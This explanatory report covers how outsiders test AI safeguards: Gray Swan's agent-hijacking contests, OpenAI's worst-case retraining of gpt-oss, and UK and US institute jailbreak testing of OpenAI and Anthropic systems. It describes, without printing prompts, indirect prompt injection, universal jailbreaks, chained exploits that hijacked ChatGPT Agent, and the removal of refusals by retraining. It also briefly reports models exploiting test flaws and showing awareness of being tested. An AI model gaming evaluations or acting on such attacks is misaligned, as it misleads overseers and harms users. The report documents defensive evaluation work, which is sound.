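### Gray Swan's competitions for attacking agents

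Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs contests in which participants attack models from many developers. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute held one on AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 of the attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded.

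Each scenario had a rule that participants tried to make the agent break. In one, a medical assistant had access to the records of 100 patients, and the participant had to make it reveal another patient's records. The tools and data were simulated. Some scenarios assumed that the user attacked the agent directly. Others assumed that an outsider hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as an email or a web page, which is called indirect prompt injection. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, and direct attacks in 5.7%.

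Participants broke every model in every scenario. Gray Swan (2025) published success rates from 1.47% for a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% for Llama 3.3, but kept seven models anonymous at their developers' request, so people choosing a product can compare only the named models.

A smaller contest followed, with a $40,000 prize pool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. This time, to succeed, an attack usually had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply to the user. Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, again against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

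These rates do not estimate the danger in everyday use. Participants could read the whole conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action to cause, advantages that real attackers seldom have. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any extra filters, so the contest tested the models without some protections that customers might have. They judged each attack on a single run, although many winning attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model.

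Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, on 20 October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the first competition offered $300,000, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, for indirect prompt injections. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. Public contests use models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes test models without safeguards.

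Agents can do more damage than chatbots if a test goes wrong. The company therefore monitors the agents and has both staff and outsiders try to escape from the simulated environments. It bans participants who ignore a misbehaving agent.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people now have both the skill and the patience for this work. The best participant on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots, but attacking an agent requires more technical preparation. The new Arena offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Gray Swan invites its best performers to join paid testing for clients.

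### How the findings reach developers

In its own bounties, Anthropic receives the reports directly and can use them in the next version of the filters. For one set of tests, it used about 7,000 exchanges from participants whose work it had kept out of the training data.

Access to the findings from Gray Swan's contests has varied by contest and recipient. Sponsoring developers got the full set of attacks from the 2025 contest. Under that contest's rules, in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, participants had to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after it ended. After the next contest, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones. The UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received everything. The public got 95 attacks on one open model, none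 of which had worked on any closed model.

The organisers also turned the best attacks into tests that developers can repeat. The 2025 contest produced a private benchmark of 4,700 attacks. When Zou and colleagues ran these on 19 models, most of the models broke nearly every rule within 10 to 100 tries.

Gray Swan has used attacks from the Arena to train Shade, a program that attacks models automatically. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Shade attacking a new model in 85 situations taken from real agents' work. An attack found by a contestant can therefore help test a model built later. But Gray Swan trained Shade for that test against Claude models, so another model might look safer than it is.

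The contest papers give success rates and describe who received the data, but readers can't trace an individual attack to a developer's fix and retest.

### Microsoft's grants to university labs

Microsoft took a different approach to paying outsiders in July 2026, when *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), with gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. The University of Washington received $25,000, according to *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026), and NYU (2026) reported the same amount. If every lab received that much, the gifts totaled $450,000.

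Microsoft attaches no conditions or deliverables to the gifts and says it doesn't want to steer the research towards its products' needs. This protects the labs' independence, but it also means the gift itself doesn't oblige a lab to test a Microsoft model or report a flaw to the company. The second part of EXTRA gives findings a more direct route to Microsoft. A network of specialists will join the company's red team to test areas its own staff may not fully cover, such as particular languages, regions and technical fields.

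### Whether prizes attract the wrong attacks

One objection to contests is that participants will look for attacks that score quickly and miss those that are slow or need specialist knowledge. The prize list for the 2025 agent contest gives this objection some support. Rewards based on the number of successful attacks made up $131,000 of the $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan reported that the top five participants tied at 924, which suggests that they had run out of combinations to break. Speed decided their order. The rules also banned automated tools, which experts had used to break Anthropic's third version. The next contest allowed only one turn per attack, so nobody could work on an agent gradually.

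Participants could also reuse a successful attack. In the 2026 results, one family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These attacks gave the contest only one distinct idea, but developers can use the knowledge that it works so widely.

The organisers reply that fixed tests go out of date. CAISI argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that human contestants, like real attackers, keep adapting to their targets. Organisers have also varied what they pay for. The 2025 contest set aside $10,000 for examples of agents refusing harmless requests, and people could appeal to human experts if the automated judge rejected an attack. Later that year, Gray Swan ran a contest at the DEF CON convention in which a panel rewarded creativity and persistence instead of speed, but the prizes totalled only $1,000.

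Anthropic's bounties weaken the objection about slow attacks. In the later rounds, the four universal jailbreaks of the first version of its system took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one for the second version took 100 hours. People will do slow work if the prize is large and the contest lasts long enough. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

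The part about specialists is more convincing. Anthropic's participants didn't need to be chemists, because the company had written the questions and the grader had the reference answers. Under the same arrangement, a chemist who notices a danger not covered by those questions can't submit it for a prize. Microsoft's unrestricted gifts can fund that kind of work, but it is too early to tell whether it will lead to fixes.

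## Outside review of an open-weight release: gpt-oss, 2025

OpenAI published the weights of two text-only models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, after asking outside experts to review how it had estimated the danger of releasing them. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. People who download them can run the model on their own computers, retrain it and pass on copies. A company can repair a commercial chatbot's filters the day after someone breaks them, but it loses that option once it publishes the model's weights.

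### What changes when the weights are public

Monitoring, filters and account bans work only while the developer controls access to the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these safeguards when it releases the weights. The model keeps its trained refusals, but others can often remove them easily with further training. People have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, which novices can use without knowing how to retrain a model.

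An attacker's budget also goes further with an open-weight model, because nobody closes accounts and the attacker pays only for computing time. In AISI's tests, one long attack on a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. An attacker could therefore make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far into the network.

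The developer therefore has to do most of the testing and fixing before release. It can publish a corrected version later, but nobody has to switch to it. Before release, it can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, or keep the weights private.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of earlier open models estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That measure is a poor guide to the harm possible once someone has retrained the model to stop refusing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote more bluntly, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, that the historical way to deal with the problem was to ignore it.

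### The attacker that OpenAI assumed

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained the larger model as an attacker might. They made a version that no longer refused harmful requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out a third risk that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because they thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and further training was unlikely to change that.

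The assumed attacker has technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker can retrain gpt-oss substantially but lacks the expertise and computing power to build a comparable model from scratch.

The second part of that assumption depends more on expertise than on money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum.

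OpenAI compared the results with the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. The study therefore considered two kinds of people: a skilled team that alters the model and a novice who uses it afterwards. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training system, so their simulated team probably had better tools than most real attackers would.

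### How the retrained model compared

The retraining brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's general capability. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the others. OpenAI had rated o3, a closed model, below High. The retrained model answered long questions about biological threats better than the expert baseline but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

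The cybersecurity training made little difference. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

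They also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, three open-weight models from Chinese companies. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, usually by a small margin. The comparison favoured gpt-oss because nobody had retrained the other models or given them the same tools. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the retrained model had not reached High in either field.

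Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a release with existing models can miss small increases in risk that add up, so they say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. For example, if ten releases in a row each score two points above the best earlier model, each developer can call its own increase small, but together they have raised the score by 20 points.

### What the outside experts reviewed

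OpenAI engaged three reviewers: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats; and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied AI agents that exploit software flaws. They received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and tests, and could question its authors for an hour. The early results they saw came from trying the method on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss in light of the recommendations, so the reviewers could still influence those experiments.

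OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned catastrophic risk, improved either the tests or the attempt to bring out dangerous abilities, and was feasible within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or what an actor with more resources could do. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that, perhaps meaning no harm, retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights, which a novice could then download. Wallace and colleagues recognise that legitimate training can produce dangerous abilities as a by-product, but the budget in their threat model excludes this example.

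### Which recommendations OpenAI adopted

The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers labelled highly urgent. Some of the changes made the simulated attack stronger, for example by adding training data on faulty laboratory procedures. Others improved the measurements. OpenAI reported refusals separately from failures due to lack of ability, and it added a test based on procedures not available online.

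OpenAI published its reasons for declining three urgent recommendations:

- One reviewer wanted every test to let the model produce several attempts and select the best. OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected little benefit from repeating the rest.
- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, from the criteria for High, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI said that no other test gave the same safety signal.
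- The third was to calculate how much an attacker could gain by using an open model wherever a closed one refuses. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refused the mostly harmless test questions, so the calculation would reveal little.

The model card gives no reasons for declining the eight less urgent recommendations. METR says OpenAI explained its decisions to the reviewers, but the public can't judge those explanations.

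The published totals are also hard to reconcile. METR made 17 recommendations and says OpenAI indicated that it had adopted nine, but METR's table adds up to eight. Six of METR's recommendations were urgent. Subtracting METR's figures from the published totals leaves the other two reviewers with six urgent recommendations but only five recommendations overall. Some recommendations may have overlapped, or OpenAI and METR may have counted differently. A numbered list with the urgency and outcome of each recommendation would have resolved this.

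### The disagreement about the threshold

ProtocolQA mattered because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. METR asked for extra checks, and OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI corrected the test and ran all the models again.

The new troubleshooting test further supported OpenAI's conclusion, since every model scored below 36.4%, the 80th percentile of human experts. But this threshold came from only 12 experts. The test also had only 52 questions, which gives a score near the threshold a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

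METR also asked OpenAI to state clearly what would make it classify a model as High. OpenAI listed this among the recommendations it had implemented, but METR considered it only partly addressed. OpenAI had published expert scores for individual tests but had not said which of them a model would have to beat. It described the decision as "a holistic process" that also considered threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" (limits fixed in advance) for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

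Outside reviewers could improve the measurements but couldn't check them against the threshold for High. This is a serious gap, because the main question was whether a retrained gpt-oss would reach High. OpenAI's own white paper on red teaming had called for externally specified thresholds a year earlier.

METR published its account in October 2025, eleven weeks after OpenAI released the weights. Under its non-disclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish it. OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison of the draft and final papers from the passage about thresholds, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR made the change and says that doing so did not alter its conclusions.

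### Three forms of outside assessment

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) distinguishes three kinds of work by outside assessors and separates them from red teaming, which OpenAI defines more narrowly as stress-testing particular safeguards.

| Form | What the outsiders do | What it can add | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Test a model with their own methods and reach their own conclusion | Evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's choice of tests | Dangers that take more time, access or computing power to find |
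| Methodology review | Examine the developer's methods and evidence, and recommend changes | A better test, and a check on whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Mistakes in running the test that don't appear in the material they receive |
| Probing by subject experts | Try realistic tasks from their own field and rate the model's help | Judgement about practical usefulness that fixed tests may miss | Whether real novices would benefit as much as the experts expect |

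In OpenAI's example of expert probing, biologists tested their own scenarios on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that did not refuse harmful requests. They rated how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. An expert can notice a missing step that a multiple-choice test would not cover, but may forget what a beginner finds difficult.

OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure for large-scale retraining, although the threat model assumes that somebody outside OpenAI does. The scarcity of infrastructure is a fair reason for not asking METR to repeat the whole study, but a weaker one for limiting outsiders to advice, because OpenAI could have run training experiments that the reviewers designed.

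For biology, the outside work went further than a review. SecureBio tested the retrained model with its own benchmarks, design tasks and manual red teaming. It found the model generally better than an unaltered DeepSeek R1, but less reliable and thorough than o3. These results are independent evidence about the version OpenAI supplied, but they can't show whether a different team could have trained a more dangerous one. The model card describes no outside test of this kind for the cybersecurity version.

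Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 came out after SecureBio's assessment, so OpenAI itself compared them with the retrained gpt-oss. It relied on the results to argue that other open models had caught up. An outside check of these comparisons would have been useful and would not have required any retraining.

SecureBio has since evaluated closed OpenAI models before release. SecureBio says in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that it took suggestions from OpenAI on how to get the best performance from the model but kept control of its own methods.

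### Whether later models changed the judgement

Later open models strengthened OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss would add little to the risk from models others had released. By July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Someone looking for an open model to help with hacking would now have much better choices than gpt-oss.

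The same progress supports Wallace and colleagues' warning about absolute risk. Even o3 is now outdated as a point of comparison. In SecureBio's April 2026 testing, GPT-5.5 beat every human expert on the fixed biology tests. A new open model could stay well behind the best closed models and still be more dangerous than any model in the 2025 comparison.

These newer tests did not repeat the retraining of gpt-oss, so they can't show whether OpenAI underestimated the model's worst case. Anyone with enough computing power can try to repeat it, without permission or a non-disclosure agreement. A higher result could improve the method for future releases, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. Attackers also have more time than OpenAI's team had. They can combine the 2025 weights with better training methods and tools from later years, and the threat model has no end date.

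### Outside testing of open models in 2026

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026) and AISI published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. The network had no active defenders, and the testers gave the model initial access to it. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights.

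This test was more independent than the gpt-oss review because the institutes used their own tests and published the result before the planned release of the weights. But they measured Kimi K3 as Moonshot supplied it and did not estimate what an attacker could achieve by retraining it. They also published no recommendations with responses from the developer. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%, so it shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it would work.

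For its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training data. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is looser than OpenAI's comparison with other open models, because a model could be far more capable than every other open model and still meet it, as long as some closed model was better.

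Removing training data is one of the few safeguards that stay with the weights, but its effect needs to be tested. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved some other biology material. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. Moonshot's cuts may work better because they were in a different field and also covered the exercises used in later training. Outside reviewers, like those for gpt-oss, could examine how much it would cost to train the missing skills back in.

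Other companies released open models that autumn. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo in December with figures for coding ability, speed and cost. The announcement doesn't show whether outsiders examined the model's worst case, since launch announcements are unlikely to include reviewers' recommendations. Gray Swan used automated attacks on Beam, an open-weight model from the US company Reflection AI, to test whether outsiders could hijack an agent, which is a different threat from retraining the model for misuse.

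Comparisons with rival models have also become easier to pass. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one before Meta and Reflection AI released their own in October. A Western developer could therefore have released a much stronger model than gpt-oss and still correctly argued that it added little to what people could already download.

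## Repeated testing of misuse safeguards by government institutes, 2025 and 2026

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can repair the safeguards, unlike the publisher of an open-weight model. Somebody then has to attack the system again to find out whether the repair worked. Two government bodies, AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, have done this with OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes over several months. The companies take part voluntarily, and AISI has no legal power to demand access.

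Both companies published accounts of the work on 12 September 2025. The AI Security Institute published a short statement the same day, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which describes the work as a way to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers secure their systems. It lists no findings and refers readers to the companies' posts. NIST, of which CAISI is part, did the same two weeks later. Most of what the public knows about the 2025 tests therefore comes from the companies themselves.

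### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It operates a computer on the user's behalf and can work on websites where the user has logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI looked for security flaws in it. CAISI had already spent more than a year testing what OpenAI's models could do in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, but attacking an agent was new to the partnership. The assumed threat was a sophisticated outsider attacking the user. CAISI got early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product.

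CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computers the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent through hidden instructions, and the full chain worked about half the time. The team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for the flaws. A conventional security team might have dismissed the flaws as unexploitable, and people who only test language models might never have found them.

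OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. In its account, it does not mention CAISI repeating the attack afterwards, though this would have taken little effort. If an attack works half the time and the fix changed nothing, the chance of five failures in a row is only about 3%. Five tries would have tested only that one attack chain.

### Testing OpenAI's biological safeguards, May to August 2025

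AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer and concerned a different attacker, a user who wants help that OpenAI's policy on biological misuse forbids. OpenAI's post does not specify this user's skill or budget. From May 2025, AISI's red teaming and biosecurity specialists looked for universal jailbreaks of the safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Testing was not tied to either launch, so it could continue after the products came out.

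The access went well beyond what a customer gets. Anthropic gave both institutes similar access when they tested its filters, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

| Kind of access | OpenAI, to AISI | Anthropic, to AISI and CAISI | Use to the testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes | Prototypes and several early versions | Finding flaws before customers depend on the system |
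| Less protected models | Versions with certain guardrails removed | A range from no protection to full protection | Building an attack in stages, and judging how harmful an answer is |
| The safeguards' decisions | The written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations | Live scores from the filters | Seeing how close a failed attack came |
| Internal documents | Guidance on what counts as biological misuse | System design, known weaknesses, forbidden requests and scoring criteria | Choosing targets that matter |
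| Enforcement | Account bans off, and some protections off when needed | No mention | Testing one layer at a time without interruption |

AISI tested a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tested it again. The two teams met roughly once a week, and AISI's testers worked directly with OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI also set up special configurations so that AISI could follow up on earlier results.

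AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI writes that it "triaged" them, meaning it sorted them by urgency, which doesn't imply that it fixed them all. Some reports led to engineering changes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of the classifiers that detect harmful content. AISI tested the product end to end and found a group of flaws in which the product's configuration let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Retraining a classifier would not necessarily have helped, because these flaws were in how the product's parts were connected.

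OpenAI used a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had discovered to improve its monitors, and tested the monitors on the same set. This is a weaker check than AISI's repeated rounds of testing.

OpenAI reports that AISI thought the full system had become substantially stronger. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks towards the end, but they required sophisticated techniques, and developing them triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that a real attacker would probably lose their account before finishing one.

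That is plausible for an attacker starting from nothing with one account, but AISI tested with bans switched off, so the test counted flags without showing whether a ban would have come in time. An attacker with many accounts might last longer. The flags also come from the search for a jailbreak, so someone who copies a finished one could skip the stage at which OpenAI expects to catch attackers.

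OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns on its biological safeguards. It does not report how many hours AISI spent testing or how many flags the last attacks set off.

### What the institutes found in Anthropic's filters

AISI and CAISI both tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to stop a novice who has a universal jailbreak. The government testers knew far more than such a novice, so their attacks are better evidence of what an expert could build and pass on to others than of what a novice could do alone.

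Anthropic describes five kinds of finding, including these three. Misleading text could make early filters overlook harmful content, and Anthropic patched this weakness. Requests disguised with codes got through until Anthropic improved its detection. Universal jailbreaks hid harmful material in ways tailored to Anthropic's defences, and Anthropic made targeted changes in response.

Another universal jailbreak had a larger effect. Anthropic decided that blocking the individual attack was not enough and restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks. It did not describe the new structure. This could be the filter Cunningham and colleagues described in 2026, which judges a request and its answer together, but Anthropic's 2025 account does not make that connection.

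For the fifth finding, the testers built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using the result to strengthen its safeguards when it published.

The teams were in contact daily during critical phases. The institutes also questioned Anthropic's wider reasoning, including the evidence needed for its threat models and how quickly it could respond to a new attack. Anthropic says its public bounties bring in many varied reports, but specialists like those at the institutes are better at finding subtle flaws that require deep knowledge of the system.

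Anthropic gives no number of reports, hours or successful attacks, so its account explains the types of weakness but not how much harder the filters became to beat. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does include one such measure. It compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one took AISI's experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The ratio is also hard to interpret without an absolute time, because 40 times ten minutes is still less than seven hours.

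### Three kinds of claim in OpenAI's playbook

By 2026, outside testers were examining agents that could work for hours with tools, and the results depended increasingly on the test setup. In its playbook of 29 May 2026, OpenAI divided the claims such tests can support into three kinds, each with its own requirements.

| Claim | Suitable set-up | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the system can do a task when testers draw out its best performance | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | The harness and tools, the effort and cost, and why they fairly represent such a user |
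| Safeguards: the protections withstand a particular attacker | The strongest credible attack open to that attacker | The behaviour of concern, which safeguards were on, the attack strategy, the harness and the effort allowed |
| Comparison: one system does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of them | Those conditions, the costs and the known limits |

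A test result that supports one claim can be misleading evidence for another. A safeguard test measures whether the model refuses, but in a capability test a refusal hides what the model could do. Similarly, a standard harness makes a comparison between models fair, but it may make all of them look weaker than they are.

Under the playbook, assessors should also check whether a score measures what it appears to measure. METR, for example, estimates the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

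Test questions the model has already seen, unsolvable tasks and deliberate underperformance can also distort results. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance and saw little sign of it in the answers. But in 52% of the samples, the model's reasoning showed clear awareness that it might be in an alignment test, which makes this result less reassuring.

### How the budget changes the result

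AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often slightly shorter than a word, so a token limit restricts how much work a model can do. When AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%. A 59% gain would take a model from an average of ten completed attack steps to almost 16.

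Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the score shows what the model could do with that harness and budget, and its real limit may be higher. But the ranges are easier than many real networks in some respects. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that they do not yet include active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms.

OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. If an attack costs $50 per try and works 5% of the time, each success costs about $1,000 on average, which is very little for an organised criminal group.

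OpenAI wants the budget for testing safeguards to match the attacker's. Testers with too small a budget can miss an attack that a determined expert would find, and testers with too large a budget can exaggerate the danger. Both points are sound, though a developer has a commercial interest in the second. An outside assessor should therefore be able to set the budget, or at least publish results for several budgets, so that readers can see where the safeguards begin to fail.

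### GPT-5.5: a jailbreak, an update and an unfinished check

OpenAI's example of a well-matched attack came from AISI's test of GPT-5.5's protections against malicious hacking. Expert red-teamers found a universal jailbreak that got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including those that required it to act as an agent over many steps. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept the attack working during long tasks.

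The testers needed six hours to develop an attack that worked on the whole set of requests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That is well under the 27-hour average for the first version of Anthropic's filters, though the subjects, testers and conditions all differed.

OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards and reported a fix for the flaw AISI had confirmed. AISI tried to check the final configuration but could not verify how well it held up because the deployed version had a configuration issue. GPT-5.5 was by then available in ChatGPT and to software developers.

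The playbook describes the jailbreak in detail but mentions neither the updates nor the unfinished check. Its list of what an assessment should disclose also omits what the developer changed afterwards and whether anyone tested the change. An assessor could follow the whole list and describe a flaw accurately without telling readers whether it still exists.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company tested a later model, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, against jailbreaks from previous testing periods. These may well have included AISI's. But OpenAI ran the check itself, and a good result on Astra would not show whether the updated GPT-5.5 had been safe during the months in between.

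### Outside tests of misuse in the GPT-6 system cards

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the assumed attackers more fully than the company's 2025 post. In biology, they range from novices pursuing a known pathogen to experts pursuing a new one. OpenAI thinks a novice would need repeated help with problems, so it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to interrupt the process. In cybersecurity, it considers well-resourced groups and smaller operations. These attackers might steal a trusted user's account or split a harmful project into innocent-looking parts over several sessions. OpenAI keeps its detailed biological scenarios private but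 showed them to selected outsiders for comment.

Three groups of outsiders then tested protections that matter for misuse or hijacking.

| Testers | Task | Result for Astra | What would help in reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | See whether the safeguards refuse harmful biology requests and allow harmless ones | Refused 82.9% of the requests marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones | How dangerous the remaining answers were |
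| Four private red-teaming firms | Find jailbreaks, using human experts and automated methods | None that met OpenAI's criteria | The firms' names, hours, number of attempts and near misses |
| Gray Swan | Hijack the agent with 1,810 attacks selected from its contests | An estimated 8.5% success rate with 15 attempts per scenario | How Astra does against attacks written for it |

All of these results look better than earlier ones where a comparison exists. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, refused only 66.2% of SecureBio's harmful requests, so the share that got through has halved. But the safeguards also blocked more harmless requests, with the share rising from 1% to 4.7%, or about one in 21. Gray Swan's attacks, which came from contests earlier in the year, before Astra's release, had an estimated 27% success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol.

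The four firms had "grey-box" access, a partial view of the system's internals, with a special interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI then measured how much of the model's ability remained after a jailbreak. For cybersecurity, it used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. As with Anthropic's first bounty, a count of zero jailbreaks can leave out partial successes.

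Judged by OpenAI's own playbook, the card should also state how much effort the testers were allowed. It gives a partial figure for internal automated testing, about 200,000 hours on a standard type of AI chip, but none for the four firms. The internal searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI says it has since mitigated them. OpenAI's own testers could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The outside testers may therefore have failed to find a qualifying jailbreak because they had less access or less time, or the two groups may have been counting different things.

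The Astra card's chapter on misuse safeguards doesn't mention any government institute. OpenAI's table of contents for the GPT-5.5 card lists separate sections for cyber capability tests by CAISI and AISI, but the outside cyber capability tests in the Astra card come from Irregular, a private security lab. The Astra card does include a test by AISI of how the model behaves on its own initiative, based on cases in which models had attacked real software projects. The institutes may still have tested Astra's misuse safeguards, since their work with OpenAI need not follow the launch schedule and a system card doesn't have to report all of it.

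GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). For Astra, OpenAI had found no material loss of resistance to older jailbreaks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that resistance fell this time, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the two new models refuse. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for reporting this plainly and thought it had partly mitigated the problem. Refusing more requests on a risky subject can stop an attack that the model doesn't recognise, but it also turns away more people with legitimate questions.

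The two releases were less than eleven weeks apart and had almost the same name, but an outside test of Astra in the summer was already weak evidence about the product customers were using in late November.

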